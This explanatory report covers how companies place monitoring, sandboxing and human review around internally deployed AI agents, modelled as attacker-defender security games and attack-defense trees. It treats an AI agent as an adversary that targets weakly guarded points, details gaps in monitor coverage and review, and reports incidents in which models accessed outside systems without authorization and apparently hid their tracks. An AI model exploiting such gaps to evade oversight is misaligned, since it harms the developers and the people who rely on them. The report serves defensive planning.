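# Allocating monitoring, sandboxing and human review around an internally deployed AI agent with attacker-defender games

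## Background: AI agents inside a company and the safeguards around them

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, running inside software that lets it open files, execute programs, query databases and send requests to other machines. The companies that develop such models also use them on their own systems, above all to write code and carry out AI research. An agent with that kind of access can do damage by mistake or, in principle, because training left it with aims its developers did not intend. Companies therefore watch what their agents do, restrict what the agents can reach, and have people check part of the work. These safeguards take money and time, and no company can apply them all everywhere, so each company has to decide where to use them.

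Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is relevant to allocating safeguards because an attacker that can notice them may strike where they are weakest. A plan that looks sensible against accidents can then fail badly.

### A coding agent and what it can reach

On its own, a language model only produces text. An *agent scaffold* is the software around the model that turns this text into actions and gives the model tools, memory, permissions and tasks. A typical coding agent has a command line, a file editor, a way to run tests and a way to propose changes to the company's shared codebase. The agent's permissions determine which files it can alter, which machines it can log in to and which commands need a person's approval first. An engineer gives the agent a task, perhaps in a single sentence. The agent runs a command, reads the result and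 picks the next command, repeating this for minutes or hours until it returns a proposed change.

*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic on how it uses its Claude models internally, describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and about two hours later Claude had isolated the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The access needed for work like this also makes harm possible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, and more than 90% by November.

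*Internal deployment* means a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company, often before or without public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Such models often have access to training infrastructure, safety-testing pipelines for new models, security controls and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), describe internally deployed systems as having reduced safeguards, wider permissions and little visibility from outside.

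A *target* is a point in the scaffold where a harmful action could succeed, with a loss attached to it. For a coding agent, the targets might include the pipeline that releases software, the data for the next model and the stored results of safety tests. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a hazard analysis of a generic coding agent, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the loss of the company's intellectual property and the loss of human control over its code and infrastructure. They argue that humans can lose control gradually, without any single dramatic failure.

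Narrower permissions remove some targets, but rarely enough of them. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, yet Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concluded that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions examined. Limited access alone could not rule out any route to harm.

### What the safeguards cost, cover and miss

A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm by the agent. Three kinds matter here.

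Monitoring means that software, usually another AI model, reads what the agent does and flags whatever looks harmful. A live monitor reads an action before it runs and can block it. An after-the-fact monitor reads the transcript later, when it can only help to limit the damage. Monitoring covers far more activity than people could read, but it uses computing power, and someone has to check every false alarm. Live monitoring also adds delay. Monitoring misses whatever happens on platforms without a monitor, as well as harmful actions that the monitor fails to recognize. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published monitoring figures apply to its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI describes monitoring in "most" settings. When Anthropic tested its monitors against three real incidents from 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would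 have stopped two.

Sandboxing confines the agent to an isolated computing environment with restricted access to files and networks. Engineers have to build and maintain the environment, and work that needs outside resources becomes slower or impossible. A sound sandbox restricts every action that would cross its boundary, even if nobody recognizes the action as harmful. Sandboxing does not prevent harm inside the boundary, such as a bad change to the code the agent is assigned to edit, and it fails if the sandbox is misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists "various sandboxing misconfigurations" that the company found in its own evaluations, none of which led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

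In human review, a person reads a proposed change, approves a command or investigates a flag. This takes skilled staff time, and the agent often has to wait. People can weigh context that a monitor lacks, but they can check very little of what an agent does, and they also make mistakes. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. It is an open question how often reviewers miss harmful actions by agents. Outside testers have planted flaws in agents' work to see what automated monitors overlook, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test like this for the people who read the flags.

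Much of this can be summarized with two numbers. *Coverage* (*c*) is the probability that a safeguard checks a given action at a target, and the *detection rate* (*d*) is the probability that a checked harmful action is caught and stopped. A harmful action therefore gets through with probability 1 − *c* × *d*. A monitor that reads everything and recognizes half of all harmful actions stops as many accidents as a reviewer who reads a random half and recognizes all of them. But the monitor does worse against an attacker who knows which harmful actions it misses, because the attacker can choose those. Sandboxing fits the formula less neatly because it removes certain actions instead of checking them. An analyst might model it as a smaller loss at the target or as one fewer target.

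### Why the budget binds

Reviewers' time is the scarcest resource for these safeguards. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Monitors there check transcripts after the fact and flag roughly 100,000 a week, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000, according to the company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the total must be between 50 and 100 million a week, and people read at most one in a million.

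Human review may be stronger than these fractions suggest, because automated filters and summaries select the 50 transcripts, and a good filter would show reviewers the worst cases. It is uncertain how good the filter is, because Anthropic did not evaluate the filtering and summarizing extensively. At 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would also need 100 weeks to clear an incident that produced 5,000 flags, although the company could presumably speed up review in an emergency.

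Safeguards also delay useful work. The Decoder reported that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input, and that human code review has become the bottleneck in the company's development. Every further approval step lengthens the wait. Slow review also makes detection less useful. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

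Companies limit how much automated review they run, even though it is cheaper than human review. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. When it later searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, it first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude then read only the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged.

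Safeguards also require a company to give up other work. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. It also froze changes to its production training environments for about a month, and later stopped the riskier ones for several weeks. A company can do this occasionally, but not for every target all the time.

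### Accidents and adversaries

Where limited protection should go depends on the threat. The probability of a random fault, such as a failing disk or an honest programming error, is the same wherever the safeguards are, but an adversary responds to their placement.

Suppose a company has two targets, a code repository and a store of training data, and a single reviewer. The reviewer can guard only one target at a time and stops every harmful action there. A harmful change does 4 units of damage to the company in the repository and 12 in the training data. Nine in ten past accidents happened in the repository.

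Without a reviewer, the expected harm per accident is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 units through the repository and 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 units through the training data. The reviewer is best assigned permanently to the repository, which removes the 3.6 units and leaves 1.2. Watching the repository does not make accidents in the training data more frequent, so past frequencies remain a fair guide to future ones.

If the accidents are replaced by an adversary who can see where the reviewer is posted, the adversary ignores the repository and attacks the training data every time. Each attack causes a loss of 12 units, ten times the calculated loss. Posting the reviewer permanently at the training data is better but still poor, because the adversary then attacks the repository instead, causing a loss of 4 units each time.

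### The same problem as a game

In game theory, a game consists of *players*, the choices open to each, and the *payoffs* from each combination of choices. Here the players are the company and the attacker. The table gives the company's loss for each combination.

| | Attacker strikes repository | Attacker strikes training data |
|---|---|---|
| Company guards repository | 0 | 12 |
| Company guards training data | 4 | 0 |

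The game is *zero-sum* if the attacker gains exactly what the company loses. A player's *best response* is the choice that serves them best, given what the other player does. The attacker's best response is to strike whichever target is unguarded, and the company's is to guard whichever target is under attack. No cell of the table is stable, because in each one either the company or the attacker would do better by switching.

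The company can do better with a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Suppose it guards the repository with probability *p* and the training data the rest of the time, and the attacker knows *p* but not where the reviewer is at the moment. The expected loss is then 4(1 − *p*) from a strike on the repository and 12*p* from a strike on the training data. The attacker will pick the target with the larger expected loss. Raising *p* reduces the first loss but increases the second, so the company does best when they are equal. Solving 4(1 − *p*) = 12*p* gives *p* = 1/4, so the reviewer spends a quarter of the time on the repository and three quarters on the training data. The expected loss is then 3 units wherever the attacker strikes, compared with 12 if the reviewer always guards the repository and 4 if the reviewer always guards the training data.

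An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In this game's equilibrium, the attacker strikes the repository three times in four, which leaves the company nothing to gain from shifting its reviewer. Past attack records can therefore mislead the company about where to put the reviewer. An analyst would find three quarters of the attacks in the repository, because the reviewer was usually elsewhere, and might move the reviewer there permanently. Every attack would then hit the training data, for a loss of 12 each time.

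The mixed plan loses 3 units per ordinary accident of the kind described above, while a permanent post in the repository loses 1.2, so the mixed plan is worse if there is no adversary. With these numbers, it becomes the better plan once an adversary causes more than a sixth of harmful events. (At exactly one sixth, the permanent post loses 5/6 × 1.2 + 1/6 × 12 = 3 units per event, the same as the mixed plan.) A company can therefore prefer the mixed plan even if it thinks an attack is unlikely, but not if it thinks the chance is negligible.

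The best plan also depends on the detection rate. If the reviewer catches only 80% of harmful actions, the company should assign the reviewer to the repository just one eighth of the time, and the expected loss rises to 3.6. If the detection rate is below two thirds, the company should leave the repository unguarded. A company that is wrong about a safeguard's strength can therefore put it in the wrong place as well as misjudge the remaining risk.

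The example is much simplified. It treats the game as zero-sum, but a real agent with odd aims might care about targets the company hardly values. It also sets no penalty for an attacker who is caught. Researchers call the larger version of the problem, with many targets and a defender who commits to a plan first, a *security game*.

There are hardly any past frequencies for AI agents. Carlucci and colleagues considered the usual quantitative method, which splits a threat into steps and gives each step a probability, but did not use it. Nobody has an established way to break loss of control into such steps, the historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. A game also requires numbers for the losses, the coverage and the detection rates, but it does not require an estimate of how often an attacker will choose each target, because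 that follows from the attacker's best response.

### The model as a possible attacker

Delaney and colleagues organize the risk from internal use around three factors used in criminal investigation. *Means* is the ability to cause harm, including the ability to do so covertly. *Motive* is the inclination to cause it. *Opportunity* is the chance to cause it undetected, given the permissions and safeguards in place. Deliberate harm requires all three, and they apply to a malicious employee as well as to a model. Tests of coding and research skill provide evidence about means. Evidence about motive comes partly from experiments in which a model appears to be unobserved, and a company's permissions and monitoring provide evidence about opportunity.

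Delaney and colleagues expect some of the three kinds of evidence to hold up better over time than others. A safety argument based on missing means weakens as models improve. One based on missing opportunity holds up best when testers regularly attack the safeguards. They expect motive to matter most in the long run, because safeguards alone would be a fragile defense against a very capable model. Placing monitors, sandboxes and reviewers affects only opportunity. An attacker-defender game therefore takes motive as given and is used to estimate how much harm the remaining opportunity allows.

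Nobody can yet rule out that an internally deployed agent pursues unintended goals, so safeguard planning takes this as given. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment tests, which look for signs of such goals, recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The planning assumption is not a finding about any model. Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous coherent goals, and in April 2026 it rated the overall risk from the model as very low, though higher than for its predecessors.

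Real incidents have made the assumption more plausible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, made public in July 2026, in which OpenAI models under internal testing compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies acknowledged that they had run the models without some of their usual safeguards, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

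These events are less clear evidence about motive. Anthropic judged the behavior in its four cases misaligned and reckless, but found that the models had kept to their assigned exercises and had not tried to conceal anything. People had put those models in a thinly guarded environment that the models had not sought out. The Hugging Face case is closer to the adversary in the table. Sam Manning of the research institute GovAI told reporters that the agents had tried to cover their tracks.

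Legislators have begun to regulate these risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly the same text, require developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers must also review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company, and must report on internal-use risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 also gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. In Illinois, SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party.

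European law is less definite. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which applies only to companies that sign it, calls for protection against insider threats, including sabotage by a model or a model's theft of its own weights. Signatories must also describe their security measures to the European AI Office. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the Code only hints at AI research done inside the developer. Regulators also have trouble checking what developers tell them, because they cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. Kwon and Casper call this gap circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. The California and New York laws hold a developer to the plan it publishes but set no minimum standard for that plan, so the company decides how much monitoring, sandboxing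 and review each target gets.

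## Airport patrols: spreading guards when the attacker watches first

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a computer program to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The program solves a game much like the one between the company and its attacker, but with more targets and an attacker who watches the police before choosing a target. The US air marshals and the Coast Guard later adopted programs built on the same mathematics.

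### Roads, flights and harbors

The airport has eight terminals and several roads leading in, and the police have too few officers and dogs to watch them all. Before 2007 they ran one checkpoint a day. It stayed in place all day, and its location followed a fixed, repeating sequence, according to Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. An attacker who recorded the locations could predict the next one.

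*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes ARMOR, the program that replaced this routine. Officers enter the number of checkpoints or dog teams they have for each day. Stored formulas give each road or terminal a value based on factors such as passenger numbers and the publicity an attack there would bring. ARMOR calculates how often each place should have a guard, then draws a schedule at random with those frequencies. The officers receive a spreadsheet with a row for every hour and a column for every terminal. They can force or forbid a checkpoint at a given place and time, but in practice they did not change the schedules. By January 2009, they had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints that ARMOR scheduled.

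The Federal Air Marshal Service puts undercover officers on passenger flights. It has thousands of marshals for tens of thousands of flights a day, and each marshal has to fly a tour that ends where it began. The service already described randomness as a key feature of its deployments in a statement published by Teamcore (2008), the research group behind these programs. In October 2009 it began piloting IRIS, a program that recommends tours for marshals on international flights. The model needs four numbers for every flight, or 10,284 for the 2,571 flights in one test week. Staff instead supplied 114 values describing features that flights share, and IRIS calculated each flight's numbers from those.

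The Coast Guard's program, PROTECT, has scheduled boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. The Coast Guard chose Boston for the trial partly because of its simple geography, according to Defense Media Network. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) explain in *PROTECT* that the designers first treated each target as a separate stop. Boat crews felt micromanaged, so the designers grouped neighboring targets into nine patrol areas. The program recommends when a patrol should leave, which areas to visit and what to do in each. Risk analysts set the value of each target by estimating deaths, injuries and economic damage. Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reported that the airport, air marshal and Coast Guard programs were still in use and PROTECT had spread to New York, Los Angeles and Houston.

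### Why it pays to commit first

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. An and Tambe use a small game in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* to show why committing first can help the leader. The leader chooses a row and the follower a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

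| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Top, which gives it one unit more than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so the leader gets 3.

Now suppose the leader commits to Bottom and the follower can see it. The follower's best response is Right, which gives the leader 4. The leader can do better with a mixed strategy, such as playing Top and Bottom with equal probability. The follower then expects 0.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so plays Right. The leader averages 4.5, getting 5 half the time and 4 otherwise.

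The leader can do a little better still. If the leader plays Top with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from Left and 2(1 − *p*) from Right, and these are equal at *p* = 2/3. If the follower still plays Right there, the leader gets 4.67. Researchers usually assume that an indifferent follower chooses what suits the leader. The assumption matters little here, because the leader can play Top slightly less than two thirds of the time, which gives the follower a definite reason to play Right and barely lowers the leader's payoff.

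A promise alone would not be enough. Once the follower has settled on Right, the leader would gain by always playing Top, and a follower who expected this would play Left. Police avoid this problem because they patrol every day, so an attacker who watches them learns what they actually do.

### The security-game model

In a security game, the defender is the leader and the attacker is the follower. Each target has four payoffs, two for each player, depending on whether a guard covers it at the time of the attack. Jain and colleagues give this example for a single target:

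| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

The payoffs can differ from target to target, but guarding a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker. The game need not be zero-sum, since a captured terrorist may still value the publicity. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it is guarded, so the positions of the other guards don't matter.

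This last assumption greatly simplifies the problem. There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 guards at 100 targets, but 100 numbers are enough to describe the defender's plan, one coverage probability for each target. This list is called the *coverage vector*. If each guard can cover any one target at a time, the probabilities can take any values between 0 and 1 that add up to no more than the number of guards.

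For a target with coverage *c*, each player's expected payoff is

*c* × (covered payoff) + (1 − *c*) × (uncovered payoff).

In the example, the attacker's expected payoff is 30 − 40*c*, which falls to zero when a guard is there three quarters of the time (*c* = 0.75). The defender's expected payoff is 25*c* − 20, which is still a loss of 1.25 at that level of coverage.

The attacker knows the coverage vector but not where the guards are at the moment of the attack. Their best response is to strike the target with the highest expected payoff for them. If several targets tie, the attacker chooses the one that is best for the defender. The defender's optimal plan is the coverage vector that maximizes the defender's expected payoff, given how the attacker will respond to it. Game theorists call this pair of strategies a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*.

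Ties are common in these games because a good plan tends to create them. Sinha, Fang and colleagues, in *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), give an example with four targets and two guards. The best coverage is 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of zero at every target. The defender expects −0.5 from an attack on the first target and −4.67 from an attack on the fourth. Under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker strikes the first. A defender who knows the attacker's payoffs can make this happen by reducing coverage there very slightly. Taylor and colleagues tested how much the rule mattered for the airport's dog patrols by recalculating the results for attackers who broke ties at random or in the way that hurt the police most. The police's payoffs changed little.

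A guard may fail to stop an attack. The airport payoffs account for this by reflecting how likely a checkpoint is to intercept an attacker. The Boston model multiplies the probability that a boat visits a target by the probability that its crew's activity there succeeds, which is the same as multiplying coverage by detection rate. ARMOR can also handle several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs. If the police think there is a 20% chance of facing a well-funded terrorist and an 80% chance of facing an amateur, ARMOR finds the plan with the best average result for that mix.

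### The equalizing rule

In the zero-sum case, the defender can work out the best coverage by hand. Suppose that guards always stop an attack on the target they cover, leaving the attacker with nothing, and that an attack on an unguarded target worth *v* gains the attacker *v*. If the target has coverage *c*, the attacker's expected gain is *v*(1 − *c*). The attacker chooses the target with the largest expected gain, so the defender sets coverage to make the largest expected gain as small as possible.

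If that largest gain is *u*, every target must satisfy *v*(1 − *c*) ≤ *u*, so its coverage *c* must be at least 1 − *u*/*v*. A target worth less than *u* needs no guard, because the attacker can gain more elsewhere. Covering any target beyond its minimum is wasteful, since the attacker would strike another target that still yields *u*. The defender should therefore cover each target worth more than *u* just enough that attacking it yields exactly *u*.

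The number of guards determines *u*. With *m* guards and *k* protected targets, the coverage probabilities 1 − *u*/*v* must add up to *m*. Solving for *u* gives

*u* = (*k* − *m*) / (sum of 1/*v* over the protected targets).

Suppose one guard covers two terminals, A worth 10 and B worth 5. While the guard spends less than half the time at A, the attacker expects to gain more than 5 there, so B needs no protection. Once the expected gain at both is 5, the defender divides the rest of the guard's time so that the two gains fall together. The formula gives *u* = 1/(1/10 + 1/5) = 3.33. Coverage is 1 − 3.33/10 = 2/3 at A and 1 − 3.33/5 = 1/3 at B, and the defender loses 3.33 on average whichever terminal is attacked. If the guard always stood at A, the attacker would strike B and the defender would lose 5. If the guard's time were divided equally, the attacker would strike A and the expected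 loss would also be 5.

Coverage is proportional to value in this example, but not in general. A new terminal C worth 2 would get no coverage, because 2 is less than 3.33, and the plan would stay the same. A defender who divided the guard's time in proportion to value would spend some of it at C and only 10/17 of it at A, where the average loss from an attack would then be 4.12. If the defender hired a second guard, *u* would fall to 1.25 and C would need a guard three eighths of the time. A target that is safe to ignore when there are few guards can need protection when there are more, because better protection elsewhere makes it relatively more attractive.

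If guards stop only a fraction *d* of the attacks they meet, a protected target needs coverage of (1 − *u*/*v*)/*d*, capped at 1, so weak safeguards use up the budget faster.

### If the attacker cannot watch

Some attackers strike without studying the defenses, and undercover marshals are hard to observe. In either case, the players in effect choose at the same time, and the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, the kind of equilibrium defined for the company's game. The two approaches can lead to different plans. In the small game above, the leader should mix Top and Bottom if the follower is watching and always play Top if not. A defender who does not know whether the attacker is watching would seem to have to guess.

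Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, prove that in many security games the defender does not need to guess whether the attacker watches first. They also show that the defender's Nash equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best expected payoff. This is the equalizing rule applied to the attacker's payoffs, and it holds even if the game is not zero-sum. The defender does not need to know which equilibrium the attacker has in mind either, because any of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

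Korzhyk and colleagues then prove that every optimal Stackelberg plan is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. This condition lets the defender lower the coverage of one target without affecting the others. If a plan left the attacker with more than the lowest payoff the defender could force, the defender could rearrange coverage so that the attacker's favorite targets were all better protected but were still the favorites. The attacker would strike one of them and the defender would do better than before, so the plan could not have been optimal.

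The airport meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place at a time. The police can therefore use the Stackelberg plan whether or not anyone is watching. It is the best plan against an attacker who has studied it, and it is also a best response to an attacker who hasn't studied it but plays an equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game, the defender could publish the coverage probabilities without doing any worse, as long as the actual schedule stayed secret.

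Air marshals do not naturally meet the condition, because they have to fly whole tours. Korzhyk and colleagues construct an example that can be read as one marshal choosing between two tours. One covers flights W and X, and the other covers Y and Z, which the attacker never wants to strike. The defender much prefers an attack on W to one on X. If the defender commits to having the marshal spend half the time on Y and Z, W and X become equally attractive to the attacker, who then strikes W under the tie-breaking rule, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. If the attacker cannot see the plan, time spent on Y and Z cannot influence the attacker's choice. In equilibrium the marshal always covers W and X, the attacker strikes X, and the defender gets −2.

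Such cases seem to be rare. In simulated games that broke the condition, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the Stackelberg plan was almost always a Nash equilibrium strategy anyway. Exceptions were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. This may matter for a company that runs thousands of copies of the same AI agent, if the copies could act together.

### Evidence from the deployments

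Nobody has measured whether these programs prevented any attacks, so the available evidence is indirect. Terrorist attacks are rare, and deterred attacks usually leave no record. Taylor and colleagues point out that switching a program on and off to compare results would be impractical and possibly unethical.

In simulations, the programs outperform evenly spread coverage. Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with patrols spread evenly at random. Three teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six evenly spread teams gave them −1.47. For air marshals, spreading coverage evenly achieved 81% of IRIS's payoff in the largest region tested, although the researchers had to invent the payoffs. These comparisons use the same payoffs and perfectly rational attacker that the programs plan for, so the programs were almost certain to do better. The results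 show how much a defender gains if the model is right, but don't test whether it is right.

In another simulation, a less idealized attacker looked for patterns in up to 100 days of checkpoint schedules. This attacker did worse against ARMOR's schedules than against either a repeating cycle or random schedules that never used the same road two days in a row. PROTECT, the Coast Guard's system, drops the assumption that the attacker is perfectly rational and plans for one who usually prefers better targets but sometimes picks worse ones. In simulations, its plan did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker across the whole range of behavior the designers considered plausible.

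Laboratory experiments test the assumptions about attackers more directly. Taylor and colleagues describe a game in which people earned money by stealing treasure that pirates guarded, much as police might guard terminals. Some players could see exactly how often the pirates guarded each place, and others saw nothing. ARMOR's schedules did better than evenly random ones in every condition, often by a large margin. Although the players were not terrorists, they were free to behave in ways the model did not predict.

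Expert opinion is also favorable. The airport police director said ARMOR "makes travelers safer", and outside security specialists judged it a key part of the airport's defenses. The air marshals began their pilot after an internal evaluation whose details they did not release. In Boston, a Coast Guard team that plays terrorists assessed the patrols before and after PROTECT and concluded that they had become a stronger deterrent. Most of these judgments come from organizations that had chosen to use the programs, and none measures the size of the benefit.

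The claimed savings are mostly in staff time. There are 2,401 ways to assign just two dog teams to seven terminals for two hours, and officers no longer have to build such schedules by hand. An and colleagues also report that the Coast Guard improved its patrols without more boats or higher operating costs. The comparison between three dog teams and six suggests a much bigger saving, but it comes from simulation, and the airport's real security budget grew. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that no evaluation had effectively measured ARMOR's deployment costs or any extra waiting for travelers.

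Field results are the hardest to interpret. Airport police detected 30 drug offenses at checkpoints in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. But a bigger budget had also let them run several checkpoints instead of one, so they would probably have found more offenses with any schedule. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops, but carrying a gun to an airport does not prove that someone planned an attack. An and Tambe describe a two-day trial of a related program on the Los Angeles Metro. Officers issued five citations and made two arrests, but the trial had no comparison group.

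The Boston patrol records provide clearer evidence, but only about how patrols were distributed. Before PROTECT, patrols dropped off on one day of the week and peaked on another, and boats did not consistently visit the most valuable areas more often. Afterward, the weekly dip disappeared and boats visited the valuable areas steadily. Crews also began reporting illicit activity in the port, where no reports had been documented before, but they had received better guidance on how to patrol at the same time.

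## Attack-defense trees: choosing defenses under a budget

The patrol programs treat an attack as one strike on one target. Causing harm inside a computer system usually takes several steps, and an attacker can often choose among several routes. A defense may close only one route or block a step shared by all of them. An *attack-defense tree* is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into steps and attaches defenses to the steps they block. If an analyst can assign a cost to each step and each defense, an algorithm can find the best defenses for every budget.

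### From attack trees to attack-defense trees

The method resembles fault trees in reliability engineering, which show how small failures combine into large ones. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer date the first security version to 1991 and the name "attack tree" to 1998.

The best-known account, Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), uses a safe as an example. The goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the tree. Below it are alternatives such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination, and each can split into further steps. The analyst assigns a cost to each of the lowest steps and works upward, taking the cheapest step where any one is enough and adding the costs where the attacker needs them all. If the contents are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore any attack that costs more.

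In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe now costs $80,000, the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten the person for that amount instead. A defense against the cheapest attack can raise the attacker's minimum cost only to that of the next-cheapest attack.

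Schneier's trees contain no defenses, so an analyst has to change the numbers by hand to test one. *Defense trees* attach countermeasures to the lowest steps. *Defense trees for economic evaluation of security investments* (Bistarelli, 2006) uses them to calculate the defender's return on a security investment and the attacker's return on an attack. *Strategic games on defense trees* (Bistarelli, Dall'Aglio and Peretti) applies these measures to the theft of a server worth €100,000. Thieves can break down the door or enter with keys. A €1,500 security door works only against break-ins, where it prevents an expected €6,300 of annual loss, a net return of 3.2 times its price. A €300 lock works only against thieves with keys, where its net return is 5.2 times its price.

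Attack-defense trees followed in 2010. They allow a defense at any level of the tree. A defense can have several parts, and an attacker can counter it. For instance, regular software updates may close two routes to a user's data until the attacker disables the updates.

### How a tree determines whether an attack succeeds

The leaves of the tree are basic actions, which the attacker or the defender either takes or doesn't. *Gates* combine them. An OR gate is on if at least one of its inputs is on, and an AND gate is on only if all of them are. An *inhibition gate* has two inputs, an action and something that blocks it. The gate is on if the action succeeds and the blocker is off.

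Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, give the example of an attack on a server. An insider needs a connection to the internal network and a colleague's credentials. A thief can carry the server away. An outsider can attack over the internet, unless a firewall is in place. The attack succeeds if

(connection AND credentials) OR theft OR (outside attack AND NOT firewall).

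This expression is the tree's *structure function*. It takes the active defenses and the attacker's actions, and gives 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. With the firewall on, an outside attack alone gives 0, but adding a connection and credentials gives 1.

AND gates help the defender because the attacker must complete every step, so blocking any one of them blocks that route. In another example, an attacker who wants a user's data needs both the user's credentials and a decryption key. The attacker could get the credentials through blackmail, for which the tree has no countermeasure, but the defender can still stop the attack by protecting the key.

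### Trees as games

Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2010) prove in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that such a tree can be rewritten as a two-player zero-sum game in which the players move in turn ("extensive form") and each either wins or loses ("binary"). Any such game can also be rewritten as a tree.

To turn a tree into a game, Kordy and colleagues make each of the attacker's OR gates a choice for the attacker. Each of the attacker's AND gates becomes a choice for the defender, who picks which step the attacker must complete. The attacker can therefore force a win at an AND gate exactly when they can complete every step. At each countermeasure, the defender chooses whether to use it. Kordy and colleagues also translate games back into trees. In both translations, a player can force a win in the game exactly when they have a set of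 actions in the tree that succeeds whatever the other player does.

The proof covers only which side wins. It assigns no costs to actions, so a defender who can win by switching on every defense counts as the winner, however expensive that would be. It also leaves out hidden information and outcomes that hurt both sides, both of which the paper names as future work. The equivalence therefore connects trees to game theory, but a company can't use it to decide which defenses to buy.

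### What each budget buys

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) adds a budget for the defender. Earlier analyses usually put numbers only on the attacker's actions, which in effect gave the defender unlimited money. This paper gives each side its own metric. The defender first chooses which defenses to activate, then the attacker sees that choice and takes the cheapest attack that still succeeds. This is a Stackelberg game in which the defender, as leader, commits to a fixed set of defenses instead of a random mixture.

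Suppose an attacker has three routes to a goal, costing 10, 25 and 40. One defense costs 5 and blocks the first route. Another costs 10 and blocks the second. Nothing blocks the third. The defender has four options:

| Active defenses | Defender spends | Cheapest attack left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| First | 5 | 25 |
| Second | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 15 | 40 |

Buying only the second defense is a waste, because the attacker still takes the first route for 10. The other three options form the *Pareto front*, the set of options that can't be improved in one quantity without getting worse in another. The front, written as (defense cost, attack cost) pairs, is (0, 10), (5, 25) and (15, 40).

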